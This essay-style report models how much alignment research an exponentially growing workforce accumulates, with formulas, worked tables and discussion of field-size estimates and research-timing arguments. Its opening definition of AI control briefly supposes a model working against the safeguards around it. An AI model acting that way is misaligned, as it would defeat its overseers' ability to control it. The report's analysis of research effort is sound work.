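# Cumulative research effort when the alignment workforce grows exponentially

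## What is a researcher-year, and why count alignment work in them?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems behave as the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may become more capable than those people. Some alignment researchers study the inner workings of trained models (interpretability). Others test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies (evaluations), or design safeguards meant to hold even when a model works against them (AI control). A few develop the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents (agent foundations). The field is small and has grown quickly. If alignment needs some total amount of research, and the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage each year, the date by which they will have done that amount can be calculated from the field's size and growth rate.

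The date matters because AI capabilities are advancing at the same time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting that Singapore organised to drive investment in safety research, so that it keeps pace with capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants developers to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He thinks that "even an extra year or two", if researchers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response to the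 essay's sequel, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Part of the disagreement is about how much work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough, but the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

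Time alone, as in "a year or two" or "many years", is a poor measure of research, because 600 people working on a problem get more done in a year than 60 do. Comparing the two requires multiplying the number of people by the time they work.

### The units

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics, distinguishes between counting the people who do research and counting them in full-time equivalents (FTE). The UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* (2023) quotes the manual's definition of FTE as the working hours actually spent on research in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. A lecturer who spends two days of a five-day week on research counts as 0.4 FTE, so five such lecturers count as two.

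Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, publishes both counts and uses "head count" only for the number of people. In this report, however, *headcount* (N) means the number of full-time equivalent alignment researchers at a given moment, so the five lecturers add two to it. N₀ is the headcount at the start of a calculation.

Researcher-years in alignment are easier to define than to measure, because nobody collects time sheets. The baseline figures use the count from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He looked at each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published output, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. The rule for including people also varies. Roger Dearnaley, whose essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to measure the whole problem in researcher-years, counts anyone who spends more than 25% of their working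 time on safety, each as the appropriate fraction of a person. He leaves out someone who spends a fifth of her time on safety, though she would count as 0.2 of a person under the Frascati ratio.

A *researcher-year* is the work of one full-time equivalent researcher for one year. Ten people working for one year do ten researcher-years, and so does one person working for ten. Other writers call it a person-year. The unit makes projects from different centuries comparable, and Dearnaley uses it to compare alignment with the safety of steam engines and the Apollo programme. But it measures only the effort that goes into research, so a year spent on a dead end counts as much as a year that ends in a discovery.

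Three totals recur in the calculations:

- *Effort to date* (C) is all the researcher-years that people have spent on alignment up to the start of the calculation.
- The *effort target* (E) is the total that someone assumes alignment will need, including what people have already spent.
- *Remaining effort* (R) is the difference, R = E − C.

Writers often say that a problem "needs 10,000 researcher-years" without making clear whether they mean the total or only the work that remains. Suppose a field has already done 3,000 researcher-years. It has 7,000 left if 10,000 is the total, but if 10,000 is the remaining work, the total is 13,000.

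The *completion date* is the date at which cumulative effort reaches the target. Alignment may not be solved on that date, because the target may be wrong or effort may be the wrong thing to count. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the second objection about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. Science normally converges on the truth by trying false theories and correcting them. With a superintelligence, the page argues, the first false theory could kill everyone who might have corrected it. On this view, a hundred years and unlimited retries would probably be enough, but humanity doesn't have the retries. Someone who accepts the argument can still calculate a completion date, but should give it much less weight.

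### If the workforce stayed the same size

With a constant workforce the calculation is one division:

time = remaining effort ÷ headcount

For 600 people with 10,000 researcher-years to do, that is 10,000 ÷ 600 = 16.7 years. If only 7,000 remain, it is 11.7 years.

When the workforce is constant, doubling the remaining effort doubles the wait, and doubling the headcount halves it. With 600 researchers, every 600 researcher-years added to the target adds one year to the wait, whether they are the first 600 or the last. Most people probably think about large projects this way, which is a reason to keep the constant case in mind when the workforce grows and these proportions no longer hold.

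### If the workforce grows

The *annual growth rate* is the percentage by which headcount rises in a year. At 21%, a field of 100 people grows to 121 after one year. In the second year it gains about 25 people, which is 21% of 121. This growth is exponential because each year's increase is a fixed percentage of the headcount at the start of that year.

New people arrive at different times, though, and the running total of work depends on when they arrive. The simplest assumption is that they arrive continuously, which requires a second way of stating the same growth, the *continuous growth rate* (g).

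Growth of 21% a year turns 100 into 121. Two successive half-yearly rises of 10% do the same, because 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.21, but they add up to only 20%. Four quarterly rises of 4.88% also give 121 and add up to 19.5%, and twelve monthly rises of 1.60% add up to 19.2%. As the steps get shorter, the sum approaches 19.06%, which is the continuous rate, g. In general, g is the natural logarithm of one plus the annual growth rate, so here g = ln(1.21) = 0.1906. Both rates describe the same growth, but the annual rate is more natural to quote and the continuous rate makes the formulas shorter.

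The *doubling time* is 0.693 ÷ g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 21% a year it comes to 3.6 years.

The table shows a workforce that starts at 100 people, over five years of this growth. The third column gives the work done during each year in researcher-years, which equals the average headcount over that year.

| Years from start | Headcount | Researcher-years in the year just ended | Running total |
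|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 121 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 146 | 133 | 243 |
| 3 | 177 | 161 | 405 |
| 4 | 214 | 195 | 600 |
| 5 | 259 | 236 | 836 |

(The running totals come from unrounded figures, so the third column does not always add up to them exactly.)

Headcount passes 200 between the third and fourth years, as expected from the doubling time. A constant workforce of 100 would have done 500 researcher-years by the end of the table, and would need another 3.4 years to reach 836. As the workforce grows, each additional researcher-year of work takes less calendar time. The first 405 researcher-years take three years, and the next 431 take two.

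The total depends on when in the year newcomers are assumed to arrive. If each year's newcomers all arrived on its last day, the five years would contain 100, 121, 146, 177 and 214 researcher-years, or 759 in all, about 9% less than the total in the table. This difference hardly matters for a field whose size nobody knows to within 9%, but it can explain why two people who start from the same headcount and growth rate get slightly different totals.

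### Asking "when?" and asking "how much?"

The same table shows how long a given amount of work will take and how much work will be done by a given time. If 600 researcher-years of effort remain, finding that total in the last column shows that this small field needs four years. Reading across from year five in the first column gives 836 researcher-years of work done by the end of that year.

The first use, finding when a target will be reached, requires a guess at how much research alignment needs, which is the least certain number in the subject. Finding how much research will have been done by a given date requires only a headcount and a growth rate, both of which one can at least try to observe. The guess is then needed only to judge whether that amount will be enough.

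Dearnaley asks the second kind of question. He hopes for at least five years before AI reaches general human ability, and asks where alignment research will stand by then. He estimates that at growth of roughly 20% a year, the field will be about two and a half times its present size in five years and will have done about two and a half times as much work in total. If researchers are now about 10% of the way to a solution, they would then be about 25% of the way. The factor of two and a half follows from the growth rate, but the 10% is, by his own account, a gut feeling, and going from 10% to 25% assumes that later researcher-years achieve as much as earlier ones did.

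### The baseline case and what it assumes

The worked examples from here on use a *baseline case* of 600 researchers in September 2025, growing 21% a year, with time counted from that month. The continuous growth rate is 0.1906 and the doubling time is 3.6 years, as in the table. Both starting figures are McAleese's estimates for technical AI safety, a category somewhat wider than alignment because his list includes a few AI security firms. The baseline excludes another 500 full-time equivalents that he estimates work in policy, governance and advocacy.

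On this path, headcount reaches 726 in September 2026 and 1,556 in September 2030. The path also gives a first idea of how much research a delay of the kind Amodei wants might allow. A year beginning in September 2025 contains 661 researcher-years of work, while one beginning in September 2030 contains 1,715, or 2.6 times as much. This is a good reason to count alignment work in researcher-years rather than calendar time.

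The baseline rests on three assumptions, and there are grounds to doubt all of them.

The 21% growth rate assumes steady growth. It comes from a smooth curve that McAleese fitted to the years 2010 to 2025, but he describes relatively slow growth up to 2020 and a rapid rise afterwards. Growth over the next ten years may differ from the average of the last fifteen.

1,000 people working for one year and 100 people working for ten years both add 1,000 researcher-years to the running total. Treating them as equal is reasonable for work that people can divide among themselves, such as running the same tests on many models. It is much less reasonable when each result supplies the ideas for the next, because the extra people have to wait for earlier results.

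Counting alignment work in researcher-years assumes that people do the work. This was a safe assumption when the field began, but it is becoming less so. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations. Dearnaley considers a more extreme case, which he is wary of relying on. In it, AI systems near the level of human genius, and aligned well enough to trust with the task, contribute millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years while humans plan and check it. By comparison, the baseline case yields about 5,000 researcher-years in its first five years.

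## When does a growing workforce reach a given total of effort?

For a constant workforce, the wait is the remaining effort divided by the headcount. When the workforce grows, the calculation has to add up the output of a small team in the early years and a much larger one later. Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, derives a short formula for this calculation to find how long a mineral will last when people use a fixed percentage more of it every year. Tons used per year correspond to the number of researchers, and the ore still in the ground to the remaining effort.

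### From headcount to effort

After t years of steady growth, headcount is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt)

where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Since g is the natural logarithm of 1.21, e^g equals 1.21. The baseline field therefore has 600 × 1.21 = 726 people after one year and 600 × 1.21² = 878 after two. Writing the growth as a power of e makes the next step easier.

On a graph of headcount against time, the total effort is the area under the curve. A strip one month wide and 600 people high has an area of 600 × 1/12 = 50 researcher-years, the work 600 people do in a month. The strips get taller as the field grows, and their areas add up to the total effort. Calculus gives this sum as the integral of N₀e^(gt), but a shortcut needs only multiplication.

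Take a very short stretch of time, Δt, during which the headcount is N. The researchers do N × Δt researcher-years of work. Over the same stretch, headcount grows by g × N × Δt, because g is the rate of growth. So the growth in headcount is g times the work done, and this holds for every stretch, early or late. In the baseline case the field gains one new researcher for every 5.2 researcher-years of work. Adding up all the stretches gives

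growth in headcount = g × effort added

and therefore

effort added = (N(t) − N₀) ÷ g = (N₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

In the last expression, e^(gt) is the ratio of the field's current size to its starting size. Subtracting 1 leaves only the growth, and multiplying by N₀/g converts that growth into researcher-years. For example, the baseline headcount rises from 600 to 1,556 by September 2030. Dividing the gain of 956 people by g, which is 0.1906, gives about 5,016 researcher-years.

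One way to check the shortcut is to add up the work one year at a time, as in the third column of this table, taking each year's work to be the average of the headcounts at the start and end of that year.

| September | Headcount | Running total, year by year | Running total, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 726 | 663 | 661 |
| 2027 | 878 | 1,465 | 1,461 |
| 2028 | 1,063 | 2,436 | 2,429 |
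| 2029 | 1,286 | 3,610 | 3,600 |
| 2030 | 1,556 | 5,032 | 5,016 |
| 2031 | 1,883 | 6,751 | 6,731 |
| 2032 | 2,278 | 8,832 | 8,805 |
| 2033 | 2,757 | 11,350 | 11,316 |

Every year-by-year total is 0.3% too high because averaging treats each year's growth as a straight line, and the true curve lies slightly below that line.

### Solving for the date

The table already shows that the total passes 10,000 some time between September 2032 and September 2033. To find the moment exactly, set the effort added equal to the remaining effort, R, and rearrange:

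R = (N₀/g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

gR/N₀ = e^(gT) − 1

1 + gR/N₀ = e^(gT)

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gR/N₀)

Here T is the number of years until the work is done, and R/N₀ is how many years it would take if the workforce stayed at N₀. The quantity in brackets, 1 + gR/N₀, is the factor by which headcount will have grown by then. Taking the logarithm of that factor and dividing by g gives T.

For the baseline case with 10,000 researcher-years remaining:

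1. The constant-workforce wait is 10,000 ÷ 600 = 16.67 years.
2. Multiplying by g gives 16.67 × 0.1906 = 3.177.
3. Adding 1 gives 4.177, so the field will have 4.177 × 600 = 2,506 people on the completion date.
4. The natural logarithm of 4.177 is 1.430.
5. Dividing by g gives 1.430 ÷ 0.1906 = 7.5 years.

The workforce reaches the total in March 2033, in less than half the time a constant 600 people would need. It would take 7.1 years if each year's newcomers all started on the first day of the year, and 7.9 years if they all started on the last.

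An easy mistake is to put the annual growth rate, 0.21, into the formula instead of 0.1906. This gives 7.2 years, about four months too early.

When g is very small, the formula gives almost exactly R/N₀, the time a constant workforce would take. It also works for a shrinking workforce, for which g is negative, but only while the quantity inside the logarithm is positive, a condition that Bartlett states for the mineral version. A field of 600 that shrank by 10% a year would do about 5,700 researcher-years in total, however long it kept going, so it would never reach 10,000.

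Bartlett assumes that consumption grows at a constant rate until the resource runs out. The alignment version likewise has to assume that headcount grows at a constant rate until the completion date. If growth speeds up or stalls before then, one has to calculate the effort for each period separately.

### A field that has always grown at the same rate

So far the calculation has used only the remaining effort. Someone who starts from the effort target, E, also needs to know the effort to date, C. It is possible to get C without any historical records by assuming that the field has always grown at its present rate. Headcount then started from practically nothing, so its growth over the field's whole history is simply N₀, and

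C = N₀/g

In the baseline case this is 3,148 researcher-years, or 5.2 years of work by the present workforce. Adding up each past year's effort gives the same total. The year to September 2025 contributed 546 researcher-years, the year before it 451, the year before that 373, and so on, with the contribution falling by a factor of 1.21 for each year further back.

A field can't grow by a percentage from nothing, but this hardly affects the total. At 21% growth a year, the baseline field would have had a single researcher in early 1992, and starting the count there leaves out only about five researcher-years.

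Under steady growth, C = N/g at every date. At 21% a year, effort to date is always 5.2 times the headcount, so both rise by the same factor, which over five years is 1.21⁵ = 2.59. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* can therefore use "two and a half times" for both the size of the field in five years and its cumulative work.

The running total in the earlier table doesn't rise by the same factor as headcount because it leaves out all effort before the start. It goes from zero to 836 researcher-years while headcount grows from 100 people to 2.59 times that number. If the field had always grown at the same rate, it would already have accumulated 525 researcher-years by the time it reached 100 people. The total would then rise to 525 + 836 = 1,361, which is 2.59 times 525.

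In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used data on 51 products and technologies and found that cumulative industrial production also typically follows a fairly smooth exponential trend. They point out that when cumulative production grows at a constant rate, a model in which costs fall with accumulated production fits the data no better than one in which costs simply fall with time. Similarly, if the alignment field had always grown steadily, we could not tell from its record of progress whether the progress came from the researcher-years or from something else that improved over the same period, such as computers.

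### If a fraction of the work is done

With a steady past, N₀/g can be replaced by C in the formula for T. The quantity inside the logarithm becomes 1 + R/C, which is the same as (C + R)/C, or E/C. So

T = (1/g) × ln(E/C)

If f is the fraction of the work already done, then f = C/E and

T = ln(1/f) ÷ g

The headcount cancels out of the formula. If McAleese's count missed half of the field in every year, the true headcount and the true effort to date would both be twice as large, but the growth rate would be the same, and a field 10% of the way to its target would need the same time to get there. This is useful when nobody agrees on who counts as an alignment researcher, although all the difficulty now lies in estimating f.

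Dearnaley estimates that alignment is 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one leaves out the painstaking, less conceptual work that AI systems might soon help with. At 10%, the time left is ln(10) ÷ 0.1906 = 12.1 years, which counted from September 2025 ends in October 2037. At 20%, it is ln(5) ÷ 0.1906 = 8.4 years, which ends in February 2034. He is "rather certain" that the field is not yet 40% done, and 40% would still leave 4.8 years.

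The worked example with 10,000 researcher-years remaining fits the same formula. The target is 3,148 + 10,000 = 13,148 researcher-years, so the field is 24% done, and ln(1/0.24) ÷ 0.1906 again gives 7.5 years.

### Why 10% done is closer to the end than it sounds

With a constant workforce, a project that is 10% done has 90% of its time left. Dearnaley dates the start of alignment work to 2001, about 25 years ago. A constant workforce that took 25 years to do the first 10% would need another 225 years to do the rest.

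In a steadily growing field, effort to date doubles every 3.6 years. A field that has done 10% of the required total reaches 80% after three doublings and 100% a third of a doubling later. Those 3.3 doublings take 12.1 years, as long as the field took to get from 1% to 10%.

Bartlett illustrates this with bacteria that double every minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. It is 3% full at 11:55 and half full at 11:59. The table compares the bacteria with an alignment field that has grown at a steady rate. The last column shows how long the same remaining effort would take if headcount stopped growing now.

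| Share done | Doublings left (minutes to noon) | Years left at 21% growth | Years left with no further growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (1/32) | 5 | 18.2 | 163 |
| 6% (1/16) | 4 | 14.5 | 79 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 12.1 | 47 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 10.9 | 37 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 8.4 | 21 |
| 25% | 2 | 7.3 | 16 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

At 50%, the answers for constant and growing workforces are fairly similar, but at 3% they differ by a factor of nine. People used to constant teams will therefore misjudge a growing project most when it has barely started.

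The Human Genome Project is a popular real example. In the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, quoted in Fortune, the 15-year project was only 1% complete after seven years and critics thought it impossible, but the completed share then doubled every year and reached 100% seven years later. At the pace of the first seven years, the remaining 99% would have taken another 693 years.

According to a 1998 plan on the National Human Genome Research Institute's website, about 6% of the sequence was complete, well above the 2% that Kurzweil's story implies for that year, and the goal was to finish by the end of 2003. The project met its sequencing goal in April 2003, according to the institute's *Human Genome Project Results*. Going from 6% to 100% takes about four doublings, and the project did it in four to five years, so Kurzweil's yearly doubling was about right, even though his starting point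 was too low.

Alignment researchers can take only limited comfort from this. A genome has a known length, so in 1998 people could measure how much of it was finished, whereas the 10% for alignment is one person's guess. The genome project also benefited from rapidly improving technology, but the baseline case for alignment assumes only that more people join. The genome project ended up able to sequence more than 1,400 million bases (the "letters" of DNA) a year at under 9 cents each, when its goal had been 500 million at under 25 cents.

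### If past growth was uneven

The fraction-done formula depends on a steady past, and alignment, which grew slowly until 2020, probably didn't have one. Someone with a separate estimate of effort to date can avoid the assumption by first working out the remaining effort:

R = C × (1 − f) ÷ f

and then using the general formula for T. Suppose that researchers have really done 2,000 researcher-years, and that this is 10% of the total. Then 18,000 remain, and the baseline workforce needs 10.0 years. If they have done 4,000, then 36,000 remain and the wait is 13.2 years. The steady-past answer of 12.1 years lies between the two, so an error of this size in the effort to date moves the completion date by a year or two.

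## Why does most of the effort fall in the most recent years?

If the alignment field has always grown by 21% a year, 61% of all its effort up to September 2025 came in the last five years. Cumulative effort then grows by the same factor as headcount, which is 2.59 over five years. The total was 3,148 researcher-years in September 2025, so it was 1,214 in September 2020, and the other 1,934 were added between those dates.

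The same steps work for any period. Effort to date k years ago was e^(−gk) times what it is now, and the rest has come since:

share of all effort in the last k years = 1 − e^(−gk)

Total effort doubles over each doubling time, so half of all effort falls within the last doubling time, three quarters within the last two and seven eighths within the last three. These shares don't depend on headcount or the age of the field. A field of 60 people and a field of 60,000 have the same share of effort in recent years if they have grown at the same rate.

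| Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Share in last year | Share in last 5 years | Share in last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 9% | 38% | 61% |
| 21% | 3.6 | 17% | 61% | 85% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 33% | 87% | 98% |

(The 61% appears twice because two years of 10% growth make 21%, so ten years at 10% have the same effect as five at 21%.)

By contrast, if the same number of people had worked on alignment for the last 25 years, the most recent five years would account for 20% of the effort, and that share would keep falling as the field aged.

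A field that began suddenly with a sizeable team lacks the earlier work that the formula counts, so its recent share of effort is somewhat higher than the formula gives. The difference is small for alignment, where leaving out everything before 2010, the start of McAleese's growth curve, raises the five-year share from 61% to 65%. The growth rate affects the share more. The field seems to have grown faster after 2020 than before, so the true share is probably higher still.

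The formula also applies to future dates. In the example with 10,000 researcher-years remaining, the field reaches its target of 13,148 in March 2033. Half of that effort comes after the summer of 2029, and at least three quarters of the people working on the completion date will have joined after September 2025.

### Ninety per cent of all scientists

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, noticed the same pattern in science as a whole. He opened *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with the claim that between 80% and 90% of all the scientists in history were then alive. Merton and Garfield note in *Foreword to Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* (1986) that the line had been quoted very often.

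He had explained the reasoning two years earlier in *Science Since Babylon*. In a passage reproduced on The Portal Wiki, he says the scientists alive at any time amount to "about three doubling periods' worth". The number of scientists was doubling roughly every 15 years, and three doublings take 45 years, about the length of a working life. Only one eighth of all scientists would have come before those 45 years, so the living would make up 87.5%. His range of 80% to 90% corresponds to working lives of about 35 to 50 years.

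A 1963 review of Price's book in The New York Review of Books noted that this "has been true from the beginning", because the doubling time had stayed constant. An eighteenth-century scientist could have made the same claim about his contemporaries. If alignment had always grown by 21% a year, someone in 2015 would have found that 61% of the work was less than five years old. A large recent share therefore doesn't show that a field is near its goal or that it has just entered an unusual period.

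In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* (2015), Eric Gastfriend tested whether Price's figure still held. He counted doctorates from the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China, and found that the number had doubled about every 18 years since 1961. He assumed that scientists receive their doctorates at 27 and die at 80, so everyone who qualified between 1959 and 2012 would still be alive and would make up 90% of the total since 1900.

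For Gastfriend's 53 years, which contain 2.9 doublings of 18 years, the formula gives a slightly lower share of 87%. But his count starts in 1900, and growth was faster before 1961. Counting from 1900, with a doubling time of 15 years until 1959 and 18 years afterwards, gives a share of just under 90%.

For most countries other than the United States, his data go back only to 1999. He filled in the earlier years with a straight line back to each country's first doctorate. This probably understates his result, because a country whose doctorates grew exponentially would have awarded fewer in the early years than a straight line gives. A more serious limitation is that a doctorate doesn't show whether its holder went on to do research.

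### People and work

Gastfriend's 90% is a share of people, so someone who finished a doctorate last week counts as much as someone who retired after forty years in a laboratory. Price made a separate claim about work, which appears beside his famous one in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*. He wrote that when a young scientist starting now reaches the end of a normal career, 80% to 90% of all scientific work done by then will have taken place during that career.

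With a 45-year career and a 15-year doubling time, the formula gives 87.5% for this claim too, but living scientists have done less than 87.5% of all scientific work. Suppose, for simplicity, that every scientist works for exactly 45 years and then dies. The dead have all completed 45 years, but the average living scientist is only about 15 years into a career, so the living are 87.5% of all scientists but have done about 70% of the work. Scientists who have since died did the rest of the last 45 years' work.

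Price's claim about work is also a forecast that assumes growth will continue for another 45 years, though Price expected science to run into limits before then. The share also depends on how work is measured. Gastfriend reports that patents have doubled about every 19 years since 1961, and cites a study in which the number of papers published each year doubled every nine years in the second half of the twentieth century. At these rates, the share produced during a 45-year career would be 81% for patents and 97% for papers.

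The claim about people is true of alignment, but we learn very little from it, because the field is about 25 years old and nearly everyone who has ever worked in it is still alive. The claim about work is more informative. At 21% growth a year, three doublings take 10.9 years, so someone who joined in September 2025 and stayed until the summer of 2036 would have been there for 87.5% of all alignment effort up to that date.

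According to The New York Review of Books, Price found that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the number of all scientists. If alignment followed the same rule and the field grew by 21% a year, the number of good researchers would grow by only 10% a year, because 1.10 is the square root of 1.21. The last five years would then account for 38% of the good researchers' work. There is no strong reason to expect a rule about all of science to fit one small field, but it shows how far the recent share can fall when we count only good researchers.

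### Does early work matter less?

The early years of a growing field can look almost irrelevant. In the example with 10,000 researcher-years remaining, if the field had to redo all its research from before September 2020, the completion date would slip by less than six months. The delay would be short because the much larger workforce of 2033 could redo the work quickly.

But this calculation leaves out how the field grew to its present 600 researchers. Some of them presumably joined because of what a much smaller group did before 2020. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses such effects in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. He asks whether an hour of work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, is worth more now or later.

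One of Ord's arguments, which he calls *nearsightedness*, favours waiting because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade making a certain kind of AI safer may learn that it was the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Better tools might also have made the same work much easier later. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

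Against this he sets three kinds of work that gain from an early start:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. A correction is worth more when it comes before people have built up large specialised teams.
- *Self-improvement* covers training, better organisation and other lasting gains in ability. The earlier someone acquires a skill, the longer she can use it.
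- *Growth* is work that increases the amount of work other people do later, for example by raising money or recruiting. Ord thinks that one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later labour.

He also argues, more tentatively, for starting early because some research has to happen in a long sequence of steps. Overall, he recommends doing more of the course setting, self-improvement and growth in the early years and leaving more of the direct research for later. He suggests that labour spent now on growth or a better direction could be worth ten times as much as it otherwise would be.

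In the earlier example, with the baseline workforce and 10,000 researcher-years remaining, losing a year of growth would delay the field about three times as long as losing a year of research. If the field did no research for the first year but kept growing at 21%, it would finish three months late. If it did research all year but didn't grow, and growth then resumed at 21%, it would finish nine months late.

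In practice, it is hard to separate direct research from building the field. A commenter on Ord's essay objects that a movement needs something to build itself around, because interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk about it. Ord also concedes that early research can give a field the academic credibility it needs to grow, and that a movement that stays abstract for long is hard to sustain. I think this weakens his division of labour considerably, since an early paper may be both direct research and the field's best recruiting tool.

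Ord was also writing about a distant risk. He cites a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the leading researchers among them said 2050. Those dates were 25 to 35 years away. A field that grows 21% a year grows a hundredfold in 24 years, so his figure of a hundred hours of later labour was plausible. Over five years, the field grows only 2.6-fold. A shorter wait therefore weakens the case for recruiting. It also weakens the case for postponing research, because researchers can see a nearby problem more clearly.

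In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) still sees substantial value in field-building because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Slow investments do well if it arrives late, but may achieve nothing if it arrives early.

### When the deadline is uncertain

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for direct research now. Only people already working can prepare for AI that comes soon, while many people will have time to prepare if it comes late.

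His model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose that alignment is as likely to need between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 then adds as much to the chance of success as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although it takes 9,000 researcher-years instead of 90,000. The chance of success rises roughly in line with the logarithm of total effort, so the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to

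1 ÷ x

where x is all the effort that people will have put in by the time they need a solution.

In the baseline case, x is 8,164 researcher-years if the deadline is September 2030 and about 21,200 if it is September 2035. One extra researcher-year raises the chance of success 2.6 times as much with the 2030 deadline as with the 2035 deadline, and 17 times as much as with a 2045 deadline. At these growth rates and other things being equal, someone choosing between research that would help only if the deadline is 2030 and research that would help only if it is 2045 should prefer the former unless the 2045 deadline is at least 17 times as likely.

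This argument for working on early deadlines is easily confused with the claim that early researchers achieve more because they come first. In the comments on Ord's essay, one reader suggested that people who start sooner do a larger fraction of the total. Another replied that if they take the easy problems, they leave harder ones for everybody else, so "these effects should cancel out". The reply fits Cotton-Barratt's formula, in which x is the total research effort by the deadline, so removing one researcher-year from 2015 lowers the chance of success exactly as much as removing one from 2025.

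The commenter made an exception for fields where the amount of work depends on how much people have already done, because early work there brings forward everything that follows. He doubted that AI safety was such a field, but Cotton-Barratt bases a second model, of growth, on the assumption that it is. In that model, raising the total effort by 1% today raises it by 1% at every later date. Because the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% is worth the same whether the deadline is near or far.

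As the field grows, 1% of the effort to date represents more work. In the baseline case, it was 31 researcher-years in September 2025. Ten years earlier, when the total was 468 researcher-years, it was less than five. A researcher-year in 2015 therefore added 6.7 times as large a share to the total as one in 2025, because the total grew by that factor over the decade. The two models differ in whether research causes more research or people would have joined anyway as AI became more important. A smooth growth curve is consistent with both.

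Cotton-Barratt used the models to compare safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He asked researchers at the institute for the inputs. Their median estimates were:

- AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the later period.
- Present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, allowing for nearsightedness.
- The later problem would receive ten times as much effort in total.
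- It had already received three times as much.

If the work has no effect on growth, work on the early case is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later case. If only growth counts, the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to lie between these two, and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early AI.

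The estimates support only a weak conclusion because the institute's researchers disagreed so much. Multiplying their lowest estimates for the direct comparison gives 0.12, while multiplying their highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially. More recently, MacAskill and Taylor (2026) worry in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that thinking mainly about early AI leads people to consider too narrow a range of projects.

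The 0.22 is probably the estimate that now looks least accurate. Ord quotes Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. This is one developer's forecast, but it falls well inside the period that the institute's researchers had thought much less likely. In the discussion of his announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt gave examples of work that might pay off if AI came soon, such as containment mechanisms and good data on human values, though he thought they could all turn out to be useless. Containment is now close to the concerns of AI control, so a researcher who started on it in 2015 would have had a long head start in a field that was then tiny.

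The most recent years can have a much larger share of the effort than of the value, if a year's value is the rise in the chance of success during that year. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, the chance of success rises in proportion to the logarithm of total effort. Under steady growth that logarithm rises by the same amount every year, whether the field has ten people or 600. In the baseline field, total effort would have taken about 30 years to grow from 10 to 3,148 researcher-years. The last five of those years would contain 61% of the effort but only a sixth of the rise in the chance of success.

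## How much alignment research has been done, and how fast has the workforce grown?

The figure of 3,148 researcher-years depends on a headcount of 600 and growth of 21% a year. Both come from Stephen McAleese, who has counted the field's workforce twice.

### Two headcounts

McAleese made his first count in 2022, for *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. He listed the organisations doing technical work to reduce existential risk from AI and estimated the number of staff at each from much the same sources as in 2025, sometimes also asking people who worked there. For OpenAI and DeepMind, he counted the people who had written safety publications. He then went through roughly six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and added about 80 authors who did not belong to any of the listed organisations. They were independent researchers,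 graduate students and people in training programmes.

The total was 277, which he rounded to 300. He got his range of 99 to 558 by adding up the lowest plausible figures for every organisation and, separately, the highest. This makes the range wider than it needs to be, because he is unlikely to have been wrong in the same direction about all of them.

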